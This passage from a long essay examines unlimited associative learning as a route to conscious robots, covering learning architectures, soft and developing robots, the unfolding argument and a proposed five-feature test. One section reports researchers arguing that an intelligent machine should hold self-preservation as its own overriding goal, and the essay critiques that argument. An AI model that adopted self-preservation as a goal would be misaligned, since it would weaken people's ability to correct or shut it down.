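| 7. Communication | Reports of the machine's state and intentions to another machine | None |
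| 8. Thought | Probably mental simulation and imagination | None required |
| 9. Language | Reports that convey emotion, intention and a sense of self | None |
| 10. Kindergarten | A course of experience with a teacher or caretaker | Learning history, without a teacher |

The lists overlap considerably in the first six steps, even though Edelman was thinking about the mammalian brain and Ginsburg and Jablonka about the earliest animals that might have had experiences. They differ in the evidence required to demonstrate consciousness. Edelman wanted an accurate report, through communication and eventually language, whereas Ginsburg and Jablonka use learning so that animals without language can qualify. A robot that completed the first six steps could succeed by their standard and still be four steps short of Edelman's.

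Edelman's plan has no separate step for time gaps or second-order conditioning. It mainly describes the brain and body a machine should have, while the five features describe what the machine should be able to learn, so a builder could follow the steps and use the features as a test. Krichmar wrote in 2021 that nobody had adequately completed any of the steps or combined all of them in one system. Edelman and several colleagues had worked on such a machine after Krichmar left the institute in 2008, and the mental-rotation robot was one result.

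### Smaller robots and newer agents

Simple learning can also be enough for a robot to do a lot if something else processes the signals first. Morse, at the University of Sussex, gave a robot a liquid state machine, a pool of connected neurons whose activity changes with each new signal. The pool needed no training, and a simple associative rule learned from its patterns of activity. These patterns depend on which signals are combined and on their recent order, so a lamp followed by a tone leaves a different pattern from a tone followed by a lamp.

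Morse's reasoning matches that behind the mushroom-body models, except that the liquid also applies random expansion to time. Morse reports that the robot's learning was cumulative, general-purpose and partly based on interaction with people. But the robot probably couldn't remember signals for long, since ripples in the liquid fade and the similar network in the eyeblink benchmark did badly at the long delay.

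Cogbot I, a humanoid on four wheels with a camera and an infrared sensor, may be the robot closest in layout to the minimal UAL architecture. *A Cognitive Model Based on Neuromodulated Plasticity* (2016) describes its sensory, memory and action modules and a learning system modelled on dopamine neurons. These match four of the five UAL units, but the association unit is missing. Signals run from the senses through working memory to action, and the dopamine system adjusts the connections between memory and action. Feedback comes through the outside world, because an action changes what the robot senses next, whereas the units in the UAL diagram also send signals back to one another directly.

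Pentti Haikonen's XCR-1, a small wheeled robot, takes the associative approach furthest in hardware. Circuits of artificial neurons control it without a computer program.

Much of the progress in newer agents that learn as they go concerns maps. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (Dzhivelikian, Bainaev-Mangilev and Panov, 2026) describes an agent that gradually builds a map from single episodes as it moves around a simulated grid it can only partly see. It combines its episodes with successor features, predictions of what the agent will encounter that give less weight to more distant encounters. The forager used the same idea when it passed back predictions of water instead of stored values. An agent with successor features therefore has a good basis for quick revaluation, provided that something like a reinforcing unit supplies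 current values.

*Building spatial world models from sparse transitional episodic memories* (He, Daigle and Bashivan, 2025) describes a model that builds a map from separate fragments of experience, so the agent doesn't need long, continuous journeys to learn it. This relies on the assumption that the same spatial rules hold throughout. Gribkova's matrix can also join links from different trips, but only where they share a landmark.

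### Scores on the five features

Scoring these systems takes some judgement, because few of their makers ran standard conditioning experiments. In the table, "shown" means an agent's behaviour in a published experiment displayed the feature or something very close to it. "Absent" means the published learning rules or inputs rule it out. "Untested" means none of the experiments described here tested for it. To satisfy "compound stimuli", an agent must do more than add up the values of the separate stimuli.

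The table's marks for the Darwin robots combine results from several machines, so they overstate what any one of them could do. The evidence from bees has the same flaw because it also comes from separate experiments. UAL requires a single learner that can apply all five features to the same object, and no system in the table comes close.

| System | Compound stimuli | Novel stimuli | Second-order conditioning | Time gaps | Quick revaluation |
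|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberslug and ASIMOV | Absent: adds the values of separate odours | Absent: every odour already triggers a turn | Absent: only eating changes an odour's value | Absent: keeps no trace of past odours | Absent for a particular food: fullness lowers interest in all food at once |
| ASIMOV with FAM | Untested: each landmark is a single, unique item | Shown: maps landmarks that carry no reward | Shown in chains that end in reward, but not with the reward left out | Shown between successive landmarks, without a controlled delay | Untested: finds new routes, but no reward lost its value elsewhere |
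| Krichmar's octopus | Shown: combines item and hour | Absent: the programmer lists all items in advance | Absent: only food or an attack changes a value | Absent: the program supplies the hour | Absent: each visit corrects a tenth of the error |
| Darwin robots, pooled | Shown in perception: features of one object fire in synchrony | Shown: Darwin V learned preferences among objects | Untested | Shown in a matching task: Darwin XIII held an image for one second | Untested |
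| Morse's robot | Untested: the liquid makes it possible | Untested: learning was general-purpose, with no specific test of novelty | Untested: learning was cumulative, which may include it | Untested: ripples outlast a signal briefly | Untested |
| Cogbot I | Untested: its layers of threshold units could detect compounds | Untested | Untested | Untested: has a working memory | Untested |
| Dzhivelikian and colleagues' agent | Untested | Untested | Untested: predictions reach back through time, but not in a conditioning test | Shown in navigation: it can see only part of the grid at once | Untested: successor features provide a basis for it |

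## The proposal for a soft, developing robot

UAL's own proponents have described what a robot would need to learn in this way. In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?* (2021), Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka start from a failure. Nobody had built an AI agent capable of domain-general learning, and they considered this a major obstacle to building conscious robots. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A machine capable of domain-general learning needs the dynamics of a UAL architecture.
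2. A machine with that architecture must be highly sensitive to its environment.
3. It must also have an ultimate value, such as self-persistence, that gives all its behaviour and learning a shared context.
4. Building it may require soft materials, which are sensitive to a large range of environmental conditions.
5. Its body and behaviour may also have to develop together, in sequence.

They suggest that a robot meeting these requirements will be able to learn across domains and will bring people closer to building a sentient machine. The premises don't support this conclusion, because they give necessary conditions for a general learner, not sufficient ones. A foraging robot could have soft skin, growing limbs and a strong tendency to keep its battery charged, and still only add up the values of blue and stripes.

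The argument is easier to test by looking for counterexamples. A machine that learned across domains without a UAL architecture would refute the first premise. A rigid-bodied machine that learned across domains would show only that soft materials are optional, which Bronfman and colleagues already allow by writing "may".

### Self-persistence as an ultimate value

Suppose the forager learns that blue striped cylinders supply charge, that one patch of floor overheats its motors and that a whirring sound comes before a collision. Charge, overheating and collisions involve different senses and parts of its body, but the forager can weigh them against one another because they all affect how long it will keep working. Homeostatic rewards partly allow this comparison by putting several needs on one scale. Self-persistence would also explain why those needs matter and would cover dangers the programmer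 never listed.

Survival is a poor teaching signal, though, because a forager cannot learn from being destroyed. In practice it needs more immediate signals that usually correlate with survival, such as battery level and motor temperature. Evolution supplied animals with such signals, but a robot's designer would have to choose them.

It is also unclear why the ultimate value should be persistence. A robot that valued only delivering parcels would still have reason to charge its battery, avoid hot floors and find out what the whirring means, because it couldn't deliver parcels if it broke. Bronfman and colleagues write "like self-persistence", so they may accept other values that are broad enough.

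Man and Damasio (2019) would probably object that the parcels are somebody else's goal. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are, and argue that an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. Their proposed machines would regulate their own states, draw on soft robotics and combine information from several senses. Man and Damasio expect such machines to have equivalents of feeling and to work better across a range of environments. They recommend much the same kind of robot as Bronfman and colleagues, but base their proposal on how a body stays alive rather than on learning.

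A designer who gives a robot the goal of self-preservation has still chosen its goal. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) therefore emphasize vulnerability in *Need is All You Need*. They write that designers of earlier "homeostatic" programs told the system to keep an arbitrary variable within a range, but the system's own operation was never at risk. A program can keep running when a number labelled "battery" falls to zero, but a real drop in voltage can stop the processor.

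They tested the idea on a network with no body at all. The network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits affect its learning rate: 5 to 9 raise it and 0 to 4 lower it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the program does the following:

1. The network names the current digit. If it answers "7", the digit would raise the learning rate from, say, 0.005 to 0.0055.
2. The program simulates training at both rates on the last 100 images and checks which version then classifies them better.
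3. The network accepts the digit's effect only if the new rate did better.

Man and colleagues made the environment unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that zeros might count as nines. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. A network whose learning rate drifted at random gave erratic results.

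The vulnerable network was safer than its name suggests, because in the published pseudocode the effect on the learning rate depends on the network's guess, not the true digit. If it misclassifies a 2 as a 7, it gets the effect of a 7, which the program has already tried out in simulation. The experiment may therefore show only that it helps to test a new learning rate before adopting it. A useful control would be a network that tried higher and lower rates at the same intervals, whatever digit it was shown. Man and colleagues didn't include one, and they acknowledge that they made no comparison with standard methods of adjusting the rate.

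Man and Damasio also raise the worry about robots that put their own survival first. As a remedy, they consider giving such robots further feelings so that the robots could have empathy.

### What soft materials add

Almost anything that touched a soft forager would change its shape, which is one way of being sensitive to the environment. But the forager can learn from the change only if something registers it. The review *Artificial Nervous Systems* describes a rubber skin that registers such changes. It combines touch sensors with transistors that act like synapses and keep working when stretched by 50%. Signals stored in the skin steered soft robots along complex paths.

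Softness can also make sensing less necessary. *An octopus-like robot arm can miss its mark* (In Touch with Science, 2026) describes a robot built by Mariano Ramírez Montero and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They fitted a rigid arm with 38 centimetres of tapered silicone, which bends when one cord pulls it and twists when another does. After a single guided demonstration, the robot could pick up a different toy in a new position, even when the researchers sent it to the wrong spot, because the tip curled around the toy. The controller of such an arm doesn't need to detect small aiming errors, so there is less need for it to learn from them.

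A soft exterior doesn't seem necessary for UAL, since Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute it to honey bees and fruit flies, which have stiff outer skeletons. Their nerves and muscles are soft, so the premise could still hold for the parts that sense and learn. Even then, it would need an argument that a rigid robot with many cameras, thermometers and touch sensors could not be sensitive enough.

Some soft materials show a simple form of conditioning by themselves. *Associative Learning by Classical Conditioning in Liquid Crystal Network Actuators* describes soft devices that at first respond to heat but not to light. After the experimenters present light and heat together, the devices respond to light alone. One device "learns to walk" under pulsing light in this way. In *Pavlovian Materials*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2020) say that such behaviour needs at least two stimuli and a memory that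 can be triggered. UAL requires much more. The designers choose both stimuli when they make the material, so the result is limited associative learning at most.

Flexible electronics have a similar limitation. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications* describes a circuit that receives one pulse for a bell and another for food. If the pulses arrive close together, the connection strengthens, and eventually the bell pulse alone triggers the response. Because this strengthening depends on timing, not prediction error, the circuit would presumably not show blocking.

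Other recent soft robots remember or adapt without learning which events predict others. In AMOLF's *Soft robots that remember* (2025), Alberto Comoretto and colleagues present air-powered machines with no electronics. A bump makes a small elastic shell snap from one shape to another, which redirects the air and changes how the robot moves. Each shell stores one bit, so the robot can record that it hit something, but not that a red lamp preceded the bump. MIT's *A neural blueprint for human-like intelligence in soft robots* describes a controller for soft arms with two sets of artificial synapses. According to MIT News, one set keeps changing while the arm operates. This helps the arm cope with disturbances, but it doesn't give value to a neutral stimulus.

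*Replicating associative learning of rodents with a neuromorphic robot* describes one of the clearer recent examples of conditioning, in a robot with conventional sensors (a camera, a laser range finder and a motion sensor). The robot learned to associate red with the vibration it detected at certain bumpers, and then steered away from red before reaching them. Chen, Shi and colleagues write in *Advancing physical intelligence for autonomous soft robots* that soft robots have so far mostly shown "rudimentary physical intelligence". Nobody appears to have shown second-order conditioning or the learning of a novel compound in a soft robot, so there is little evidence yet that softness helps with the harder parts of UAL.

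### Growing up as a way to learn

The case for developing bodies has better experiments behind it, though most of them concern walking. Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to reach a light 20 metres away. The final robot always had legs, four in one version and six in the other. In the full method, its ancestors began life as legless, eel-like bodies:

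1. In the earliest generations, the legs grew throughout the robot's life.
2. Once a controller succeeded, the legs finished growing two-thirds of the way through.
3. After the next success, they finished one-third of the way through.
4. In the last phase, the robot had full legs from the start.

Bongard compared this with four alternatives, including one in which the robot always had its adult body. Each of the five approaches had 100 runs for every combination of two robots and five light positions, for a total of 5,000 runs. Each run began with 400 random controllers and ended when a legged robot reached the light or after 30 hours of computing time.

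For the six-legged robot, the full method found a successful controller significantly faster than the fixed-body method at all five positions of the light. For the four-legged robot, the advantage was significant only at the hardest position. The resulting controllers also worked better when Bongard disturbed the robots with small random forces. He suggests this is because their ancestors had to produce the same behaviour in many different bodies.

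Evolution was slower when the body changed between phases but stayed the same within each robot's life than when the body never changed. At the start of each new phase, the controllers suddenly had a body that returned different sensor signals for the same movements. Gradual growth avoided this because the controllers had already worked in every intermediate body. A robot that only received new parts from time to time might therefore do worse than one that never changed.

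Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2017), in *How morphological development can guide evolution*, tried something similar with simulated soft robots, each made of 48 blocks. In some runs, the blocks' sizes and the timing of their movements stayed fixed for the robot's ten-second life. In others, both could change steadily from a starting value to a final one. After 10,000 generations, 25 of the 30 runs with development had found a fast rolling design, compared with 6 of the 30 without it. The developing robots typically moved more than five body lengths a second, while the fixed ones moved about one.

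Rolling is hard for evolution to find because a robot that nearly rolls over gains nothing. A robot whose body changes shape during its life passes through many forms, one of which may make it topple over in its last moments and so travel a little further than its rivals. Its descendants can then topple earlier and earlier until they roll from birth, by which stage their bodies hardly change. Development had helped evolution find this design, but the finished robots no longer needed it. When Kriegman and colleagues removed development from them, the loss of speed was small and not statistically significant.

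Both experiments differ greatly from what Bronfman and colleagues propose. In Bongard's experiment, the controllers improved by selection over generations, and no robot learned from its own experience. In Kriegman and colleagues' experiment, the changes followed a fixed schedule that the robot's surroundings could not affect. When they repeated the experiment with rigid bodies and neural-network controllers, development did not always make evolution more effective.

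Results are also mixed when a controller learns while the body grows. Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro (2020), in *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers*, note that growth does not always help and can produce worse results than a fixed body. *Some Experiments on the influence of Problem Hardness in Morphological Development* (2020) offers a likely reason. New learning usually overwrites what the controller learned in the younger body, and adult walking is not made up of pieces of baby walking.

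Practice in varied bodies, rather than growth itself, might provide much of the benefit. *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020) found that robots that grew up evolved better ways to move than robots that were adults from the start. But *Morphological Wobbling Can Help Robots Learn* (2022) reports that raising and lowering a robot's size, mass or strength around its adult value from one round of learning to the next could also help, although such a robot never has an infancy. To connect this with UAL, somebody would need to raise one forager from a small, weak body, give another its adult body from the start, and compare them on the five features instead of on walking.

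### General AI without a soft body

The failure that Bronfman and colleagues started from looks different at the end of 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments, where it must work out what to do by acting. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. He also quoted ARC Prize figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

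The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

These models have no soft bodies and didn't grow up as animals do. If their abilities count as domain-general learning, neither soft materials nor bodily development is necessary for it. Self-persistence doesn't seem necessary either, since developers train such models to predict text and do well on tasks. The idea that such learning needs an ultimate value may still hold in a looser sense, because a training objective also gives everything the network learns a shared context. The results don't show whether the trained networks contain something that works like a UAL architecture, so they leave the first premise open.

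Bronfman and colleagues could reply that performing well in many areas after training is not the kind of learning they meant. An animal with UAL keeps learning from its own experience throughout its life, whereas developers usually fix a model's connections before releasing it. The model can use information from earlier in a session, and software can save notes for later sessions, but the network itself stays the same. The Remote Labor Index is weak evidence against this reply, since an agent may complete a project with skills it acquired in training.

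ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss, because a model that works out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it has learned something after training. Saved notes may also matter more than the reply suggests. The units of the UAL architecture are functions, so a file recording that blue striped cylinders supply charge could serve as part of the memory unit if the agent consults and revises it.

If "domain-general learning" means UAL, the claim that it needs a UAL architecture is nearly true by definition, and no benchmark result could count against it. If the term means learning to do many different kinds of things, the results of late 2026 are strong evidence that a machine can do this without a soft or growing body.

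An experimenter could test the lifelong version by having one of these models control the forager for several weeks, with the model's connections fixed and its notes saved. The red lamp, the vanished cylinder and the spoiled food would all have to be new to the model, and the same model would have to pass all five tests on them. If it succeeded, soft materials and bodily growth would seem unnecessary even for the kind of learning Bronfman and colleagues have in mind.

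## Which parts of the architecture the learning requires

If a forager controlled by a language model passed all five tests, it would raise doubts about the architecture as well as about soft bodies. How serious they were would depend on what UAL's proponents mean when they write that UAL "requires" the eight hallmarks of consciousness. They could mean any of three things:

1. Logical: no possible system could have the five features without the hallmarks.
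2. Practical: no system could have them without the hallmarks within realistic limits of size, energy and time.
3. Historical: evolution could not have produced the five features without the hallmarks.

Birch and colleagues defend the historical claim. They accept that people might design AI systems that achieve UAL without the hallmarks. They also say that the five features don't logically imply each other, but that is a separate point from whether UAL requires them.

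The hallmarks are also distinct from the wiring in the diagrams. One hallmark, broadcasting information, is a function. The two-way links of the minimal UAL architecture are one way to perform it, so a system could have this hallmark without the links.

### Copying a network without its loops

Two-way links create loops, which make a network recurrent. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Unfolding Argument* that for any recurrent network, some feedforward network produces the same outputs from the same inputs, to any desired accuracy.

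Suppose the forager has a single memory unit. It receives x = 1 when the cylinder is in view and x = 0 otherwise, along with its own previous output m:

m(t) = 1 if x(t) + m(t − 1) ≥ 1, and otherwise 0.

Once the forager has glimpsed the cylinder, the unit keeps itself on. A programmer can copy three steps of this without a loop by putting three units in a row. Each receives the current x, and the second and third also receive the previous output of the unit before them.

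| Step | Cylinder in view | Unit with a loop | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit matches the looped one for three steps, whatever the forager sees, but the copy has no units for a fourth step. Copying N units for T steps takes N × T units, so copying five units for three steps takes 15. Copying a memory circuit of 64 units that updates every 10 milliseconds would take 384,000 units to cover a gap of one minute. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) likewise argues, about vision, that every recurrent network that runs for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent, but that some of these equivalents are unrealistic.

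Doerig and colleagues use such copies to argue that theories identifying consciousness with a particular causal structure are either false or untestable. One such theory is integrated information theory, which holds that feedforward systems are never conscious. Experiments on consciousness rely on reports and other outputs, and the copy produces the same outputs as the original. Researchers can't use brain activity to settle the matter either, because its relation to consciousness is what they are trying to explain.

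Only the existence of the copy matters here, because the question is what the learning needs. Doerig and colleagues also sketch a global workspace without loops, in which each layer passes its contents to the next and other networks can read any layer. This design removes the two-way links but keeps the broadcasting. The unfolding argument therefore shows that the wiring isn't logically necessary, but we can learn little from it about the hallmarks.

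Learning might escape the unfolding argument because a learner's connections change. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* offers proofs that a recurrent network with rapidly changing connections has no equivalent among fixed feedforward networks. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) grants that a fixed system can imitate a learner if it receives the learner's whole history along with the current input. He doesn't count this system as a true substitute, because it takes a different kind of input.

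The forager's first learning rule shows what the imitation involves. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no initial expectation, the forager's prediction after rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ is

V = 0.125r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

Three meals worth 1 each give 0.875, as before. The three weights never change, so a fixed network that receives all three rewards at once can compute what the forager learned. But the network needs another input for each further visit, and something has to store the earlier rewards.

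In the extreme case, a table could list a response to every possible history. It would behave as if it had all five features while having hardly any of the hallmarks, so this behavior does not logically require most of the hallmarks either. But nobody could build such a table, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

### What realistic limits add

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that a feedforward copy of a network the size of the human brain may take "supra-astronomical resources" to cover a few hundred milliseconds. That seems too high for a copy that repeats the network at each time step. At one step per millisecond, half a second would take 500 units for every neuron, which is far too many to fit in a skull but not an astronomical number. Doerig and colleagues agree that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons, but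 note that they are more efficient for some tasks, such as image recognition.

Even a small learner can bridge a time gap without recurrent connections, so a builder doesn't have to copy a recurrent network. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* describes a network without recurrent connections that handles tasks requiring it to accumulate information over time. It stores the information in temporary changes to its connections. An eligibility trace is an even simpler way to bridge the gap.

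The practical claim therefore has to be judged separately for each hallmark. The table lists the minimum architecture that the models discussed so far needed for the relevant kind of learning.

| Hallmark | Least that the models needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | A place where signals meet, with routes to value and action | Whether sending information back to every unit helps learning |
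| Binding and differentiation | Units that respond to combinations, even randomly wired ones | How to keep two objects apart when both are in view |
| Selective attention and exclusion | Inhibition that silences weakly driven cells | Whether cluttered scenes need more |
| Intentionality | Stored links to a stimulus and, for revaluation, to an outcome | Whether such a link is enough to count as representing something |
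| Integration over time | One fading number per connection | Whether the learner must also keep the stimulus in mind |
| An evaluative system | A reward signal, and a current value for each outcome | Whether the values must depend on a real body |
| Agency and embodiment | Nothing for predicting events; a choice of actions for instrumental learning | Whether choosing its own experiences helps the learner |
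| Self/other registration | Nothing, as long as the learner keeps still | How badly movement disrupts learning without it |

Binding has the strongest support, because there is a proof that adding up separate features can't solve certain problems. Evaluation and some retention over time follow almost directly from the definition of unlimited associative learning. Broadcast, agency and self/other registration have the weakest support, and Phua's experiments don't show that a learner needs a hub.

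### Conditioning in a network without loops

*Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Leem, Keil and colleagues, July 2026) shows that a simple kind of conditioning needs little of the architecture. The study used a feedforward network that rates pictures from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). The network's visual part had already learned to recognise objects and stayed fixed, while the researchers trained the remaining layers on people's ratings of video frames and photographs. On photographs it had not seen, the network's ratings correlated with people's at 0.44.

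They then conditioned the network to two striped patches, called gratings. A grating tilted at 45 degrees always appeared with one of 22 very unpleasant photographs, and one tilted at 135 degrees with one of 22 very pleasant ones. The grating and the photograph occupied opposite corners of the same image, and the network learned to give the whole image the photograph's rating. Before training, the gratings shown alone scored 5.37 and 5.48. Afterwards they scored 2.31 and 8.01, averaged over ten runs.

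The effect weakened gradually as the angle moved away from the trained one, much as conditioned responses do in people. It carried over more weakly to the other corners of the image, and it disappeared when the researchers assigned the photographs' ratings at random. Gratings also worked as cues when they differed in stripe spacing, but not when they differed only in contrast. The network failed to learn without a shortcut from its early visual layers to the layers that compute the rating, and the UAL diagrams contain no such shortcut.

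This is evidence for one of the five features, novelty, since the gratings started out neutral and the network had never been trained on them. The network had no association unit, no memory of earlier images, no actions and no feedback connections. The other four features remain untested:

- Compound stimuli. Leem and colleagues call the grating and photograph together a compound, but the network could learn from the tilt alone. A proper test would make the rating depend on a combination, such as tilt and spacing.
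- Second-order conditioning. No grating served as the reinforcer for a new cue.
- Time gaps. The cue and the photograph appeared together, and the network can't carry anything over from one image to the next.
- Quick revaluation. The experiment covered only the first learning of the association, with no extinction or devaluation.

Even the resemblance to ordinary conditioning is limited. In an animal experiment, the cue comes first and the animal learns to predict the photograph. Here the network received both the grating and the photograph, with the correct rating as a separate teaching signal. The conditioning probably depended on the network's errors in rating the photographs. If it had already rated every photograph perfectly, there would have been no error left to drive learning about the grating, as in blocking.

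Training also made the network's internal response to each grating more like its response to the matching photographs. Retraining the network to rate the pleasant photographs as unpleasant might therefore also lower its rating of the 135-degree grating. This would look like quick revaluation even though the network had never predicted a particular outcome, so a good test has to rule out this explanation.

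### The historical claim

In their reply to critics, Birch and colleagues accept that a feedforward system could in theory achieve UAL, but see no reason to think one could realistically have evolved. They have support from both sides of the dispute over unfolding. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out integrated information theory, argues that evolution favours integrated networks because they save units and wiring, work fast and learn flexibly. Doerig and colleagues reject that theory, but they too attribute the brain's loops to the need to save space and energy.

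These savings explain why brains have loops, but they don't show that an evolved learner also needs a central hub or a way to register its own movements.

Birch and colleagues cite some more direct evidence from human experiments, in which people had to be aware of the stimuli to succeed at trace conditioning, instrumental conditioning or learning a reversed rule, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Simple programs can do each of these tasks. So if the human findings hold up, they show how an evolved brain does the tasks, which is what the historical claim is about, but not what every learner needs to do them.

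No machine that people design can refute the historical claim, because its UAL would be derived. Simulated evolution would come closer to testing it. Researchers could start with foragers capable only of limited associative learning, make every unit and connection use energy, and place the foragers in arenas where all five features are advantageous. After 100 runs, they could count how many successful lineages had evolved two-way links, a hub or efference copies. If most had no hub, the claim that evolution needed one would look doubtful, although the result would still depend on which mutations the programmers allowed.

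The same runs could test another of the primer's predictions. Birch and colleagues expect that a species with one of the features is more likely to have the others, and that the features help one another develop within an individual. A program can easily have some of the features without the others, but programmers usually add them one at a time.

### One test for all five features

A single experiment could test all five features in one learner. Birch and colleagues found no such combined test in the animal studies.

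The forager needs two foods that it can tell apart and values equally, such as fast and slow charge, or two flavours for an animal. The experiment has four phases:

1. First-order training. Blue striped and yellow spotted cylinders lead to fast charge, while blue spotted and yellow striped ones lead to slow charge. Each cylinder vanishes five seconds before the charge arrives.
2. Second-order training. A lamp lights up and goes out, and five seconds later a cylinder appears, with no charge afterwards. Red steady and green flashing lamps come before the fast-charge cylinders. Red flashing and green steady lamps come before the slow-charge ones.
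3. Devaluation. In another room, without lamps or cylinders, the forager receives fast charge that overheats its battery. For half of the foragers, the slow charge does this instead.
4. Test. Back in the arena, two lamps light up, one linked to each food. No cylinder or charge follows, and the experimenter records which lamp the forager approaches first.

A forager passes if it approaches the lamp linked to the food that is still good. Since one forager could succeed by luck, the experimenter should train 20 independently. If they all guessed, 15 or more would choose correctly only about 2% of the time.

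The second phase has to be short because the cylinders lose value whenever no charge follows. The experimenter can restore their value with occasional trials in which a cylinder leads to charge, as long as no lamp has lit up recently.

| Control | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| Each colour and each pattern goes equally often with both foods | The forager adds up the values of separate features |
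| The experimenter assigns lamps and cylinders to foods at random for each forager and checks for earlier preferences | The forager has a built-in or previously learned preference |
| A comparison group sees the same lamps and cylinders at unrelated times | The forager responds to a lamp because it is familiar |
| Sensor activity returns to its resting level during every gap | The first stimulus is still present in the sensors when the next event arrives |
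| No food follows a lamp during training | The forager links the lamp directly to food |
| Half of the foragers learn that fast charge is bad and half that slow charge is | The forager loses interest in all food, or simply prefers one kind |
| Devaluation takes place without lamps or cylinders | The forager links the lamp directly to overheating |
| Only the first choice counts, and no food follows it | The forager learns the new value during the test |

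Checking the sensors is easier in a machine than in an animal. Birch and colleagues note that in experiments with smells, it is hard to be sure the smell has gone before the reinforcer arrives.

An experimenter would learn little from success alone about how the forager solved the problem. Halina, in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, argues that researchers comparing animal minds should also study errors, biases and limits. The experimenter could do this by lengthening the gaps. A forager with fading traces should get steadily worse as the gaps grow, while one that searches an exact record should do about equally well until the gaps are longer than the record covers.

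A fairly small program might pass the test. It could represent compounds with 4,000 randomly wired cells, as the bee model does, and bridge the gaps in time with a fading trace at each connection. Two outputs would predict the two foods, and a temporal-difference rule would carry these predictions back from cylinder to lamp, as it did with the predictions of water. Once fast charge became harmful, the forager would immediately prefer the slow-charge lamp.

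That program has no hub, no top-down predictions and no model of its body. None of the agents compared earlier combines all of the program's parts, so it is unknown whether it would learn. If it did learn, the practical claim would be wrong about broadcast and self/other registration, at least in an arena this simple.

The experimenter can make self/other registration matter by placing a row of posts in front of the lamps, so that a steady lamp appears to flash as the forager drives past. A forager that doesn't allow for its own movement will mistake the steady lamp for a flashing one and predict the wrong food.

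### Removing one unit at a time

If a forager passed, the next step would be to find out which of its parts it needed to pass. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) is a useful example of tests tied to particular mechanisms. It compares three simulated agents that choose actions in the same way. The first follows simple scripts for sensing and acting. The second adds a feedback loop that prolongs a sensation, an idea from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The third adds numbers that represent how pleasant and arousing a state is. None of the agents learns, and Sanyal doesn't claim that any is conscious.

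In one test, each agent touched a hazard for one step. Sanyal then removed the hazard and recorded what the agent planned to do over the next 200 steps. The sensory signal outlasted the contact in both agents with the loop, but the third agent stayed cautious for about 90 steps, compared with 5 for the others. A lingering signal therefore prolonged caution only when the rule for choosing actions used it in the right way. Similarly, a memory unit that held the lamp signal throughout the gap might not help a forager learn if the unit had no useful connection to learning.

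Sanyal also disabled the loop partway through a run and compared this with a sham operation that left the loop intact. The total sensory signal over the next 150 steps fell by 20% in the second agent and 28% in the third, and didn't change in the first. As Sanyal acknowledges, this result is partly circular, because the program uses the loop to produce the persistence. Some of the caution was also built in, because the program penalises forward movement when arousal is high.

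Lesions in the forager should therefore look for effects that the design doesn't guarantee.

| Part disabled | Failure that the design guarantees | More informative question |
|---|---|---|
| Memory unit | Can't bridge the gaps | Does it also get worse at compounds when there is no gap? |
| Association unit | Loses anything that only this unit connects | Can a forager with direct links and the same number of connections learn as much? |
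| Reinforcement unit, at the test only | Can't look up the foods' current values | Does it still prefer one lamp, which would mean that values are stored elsewhere? |
| Top-down links to the sensory unit | Can't use memory to fill in hidden parts | Does it also learn fully visible compounds more slowly? |
| Efference copy | Can't predict the effects of its own movement | Does it confuse the lamps only while moving? |

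Answering the first question tests Birch and colleagues' prediction that damage to one feature should also impair others. The experimenter needs to compare each lesion with a sham operation, and preferably also with a lesion that disables the same number of randomly chosen connections. This is fairly easy in software, because the experimenter can save a trained forager and give identical copies different lesions.

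Lesions can also reveal differences in wiring that don't show in behaviour. In the three-step example, cutting the loop leaves the original unit with no memory, while cutting the link between the first and second units of the feedforward copy only shortens its memory from three steps to two.

A forager may fail after a lesion only because it had learned to rely on the missing part. The experimenter should also train new foragers that never had the part, giving them as many connections and as much experience as the intact ones. If the new foragers pass the test as often as the intact ones, the learning doesn't require that part.

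## Whether a built system would be a candidate for consciousness

Suppose a forager passes the combined test, and lesions show that it relies on a hub, top-down predictions and a model of its own body. UAL's proponents have commented several times since 2016 on whether such a machine could be conscious, and not all of their statements seem to agree.

### What the theory's authors have said about machines

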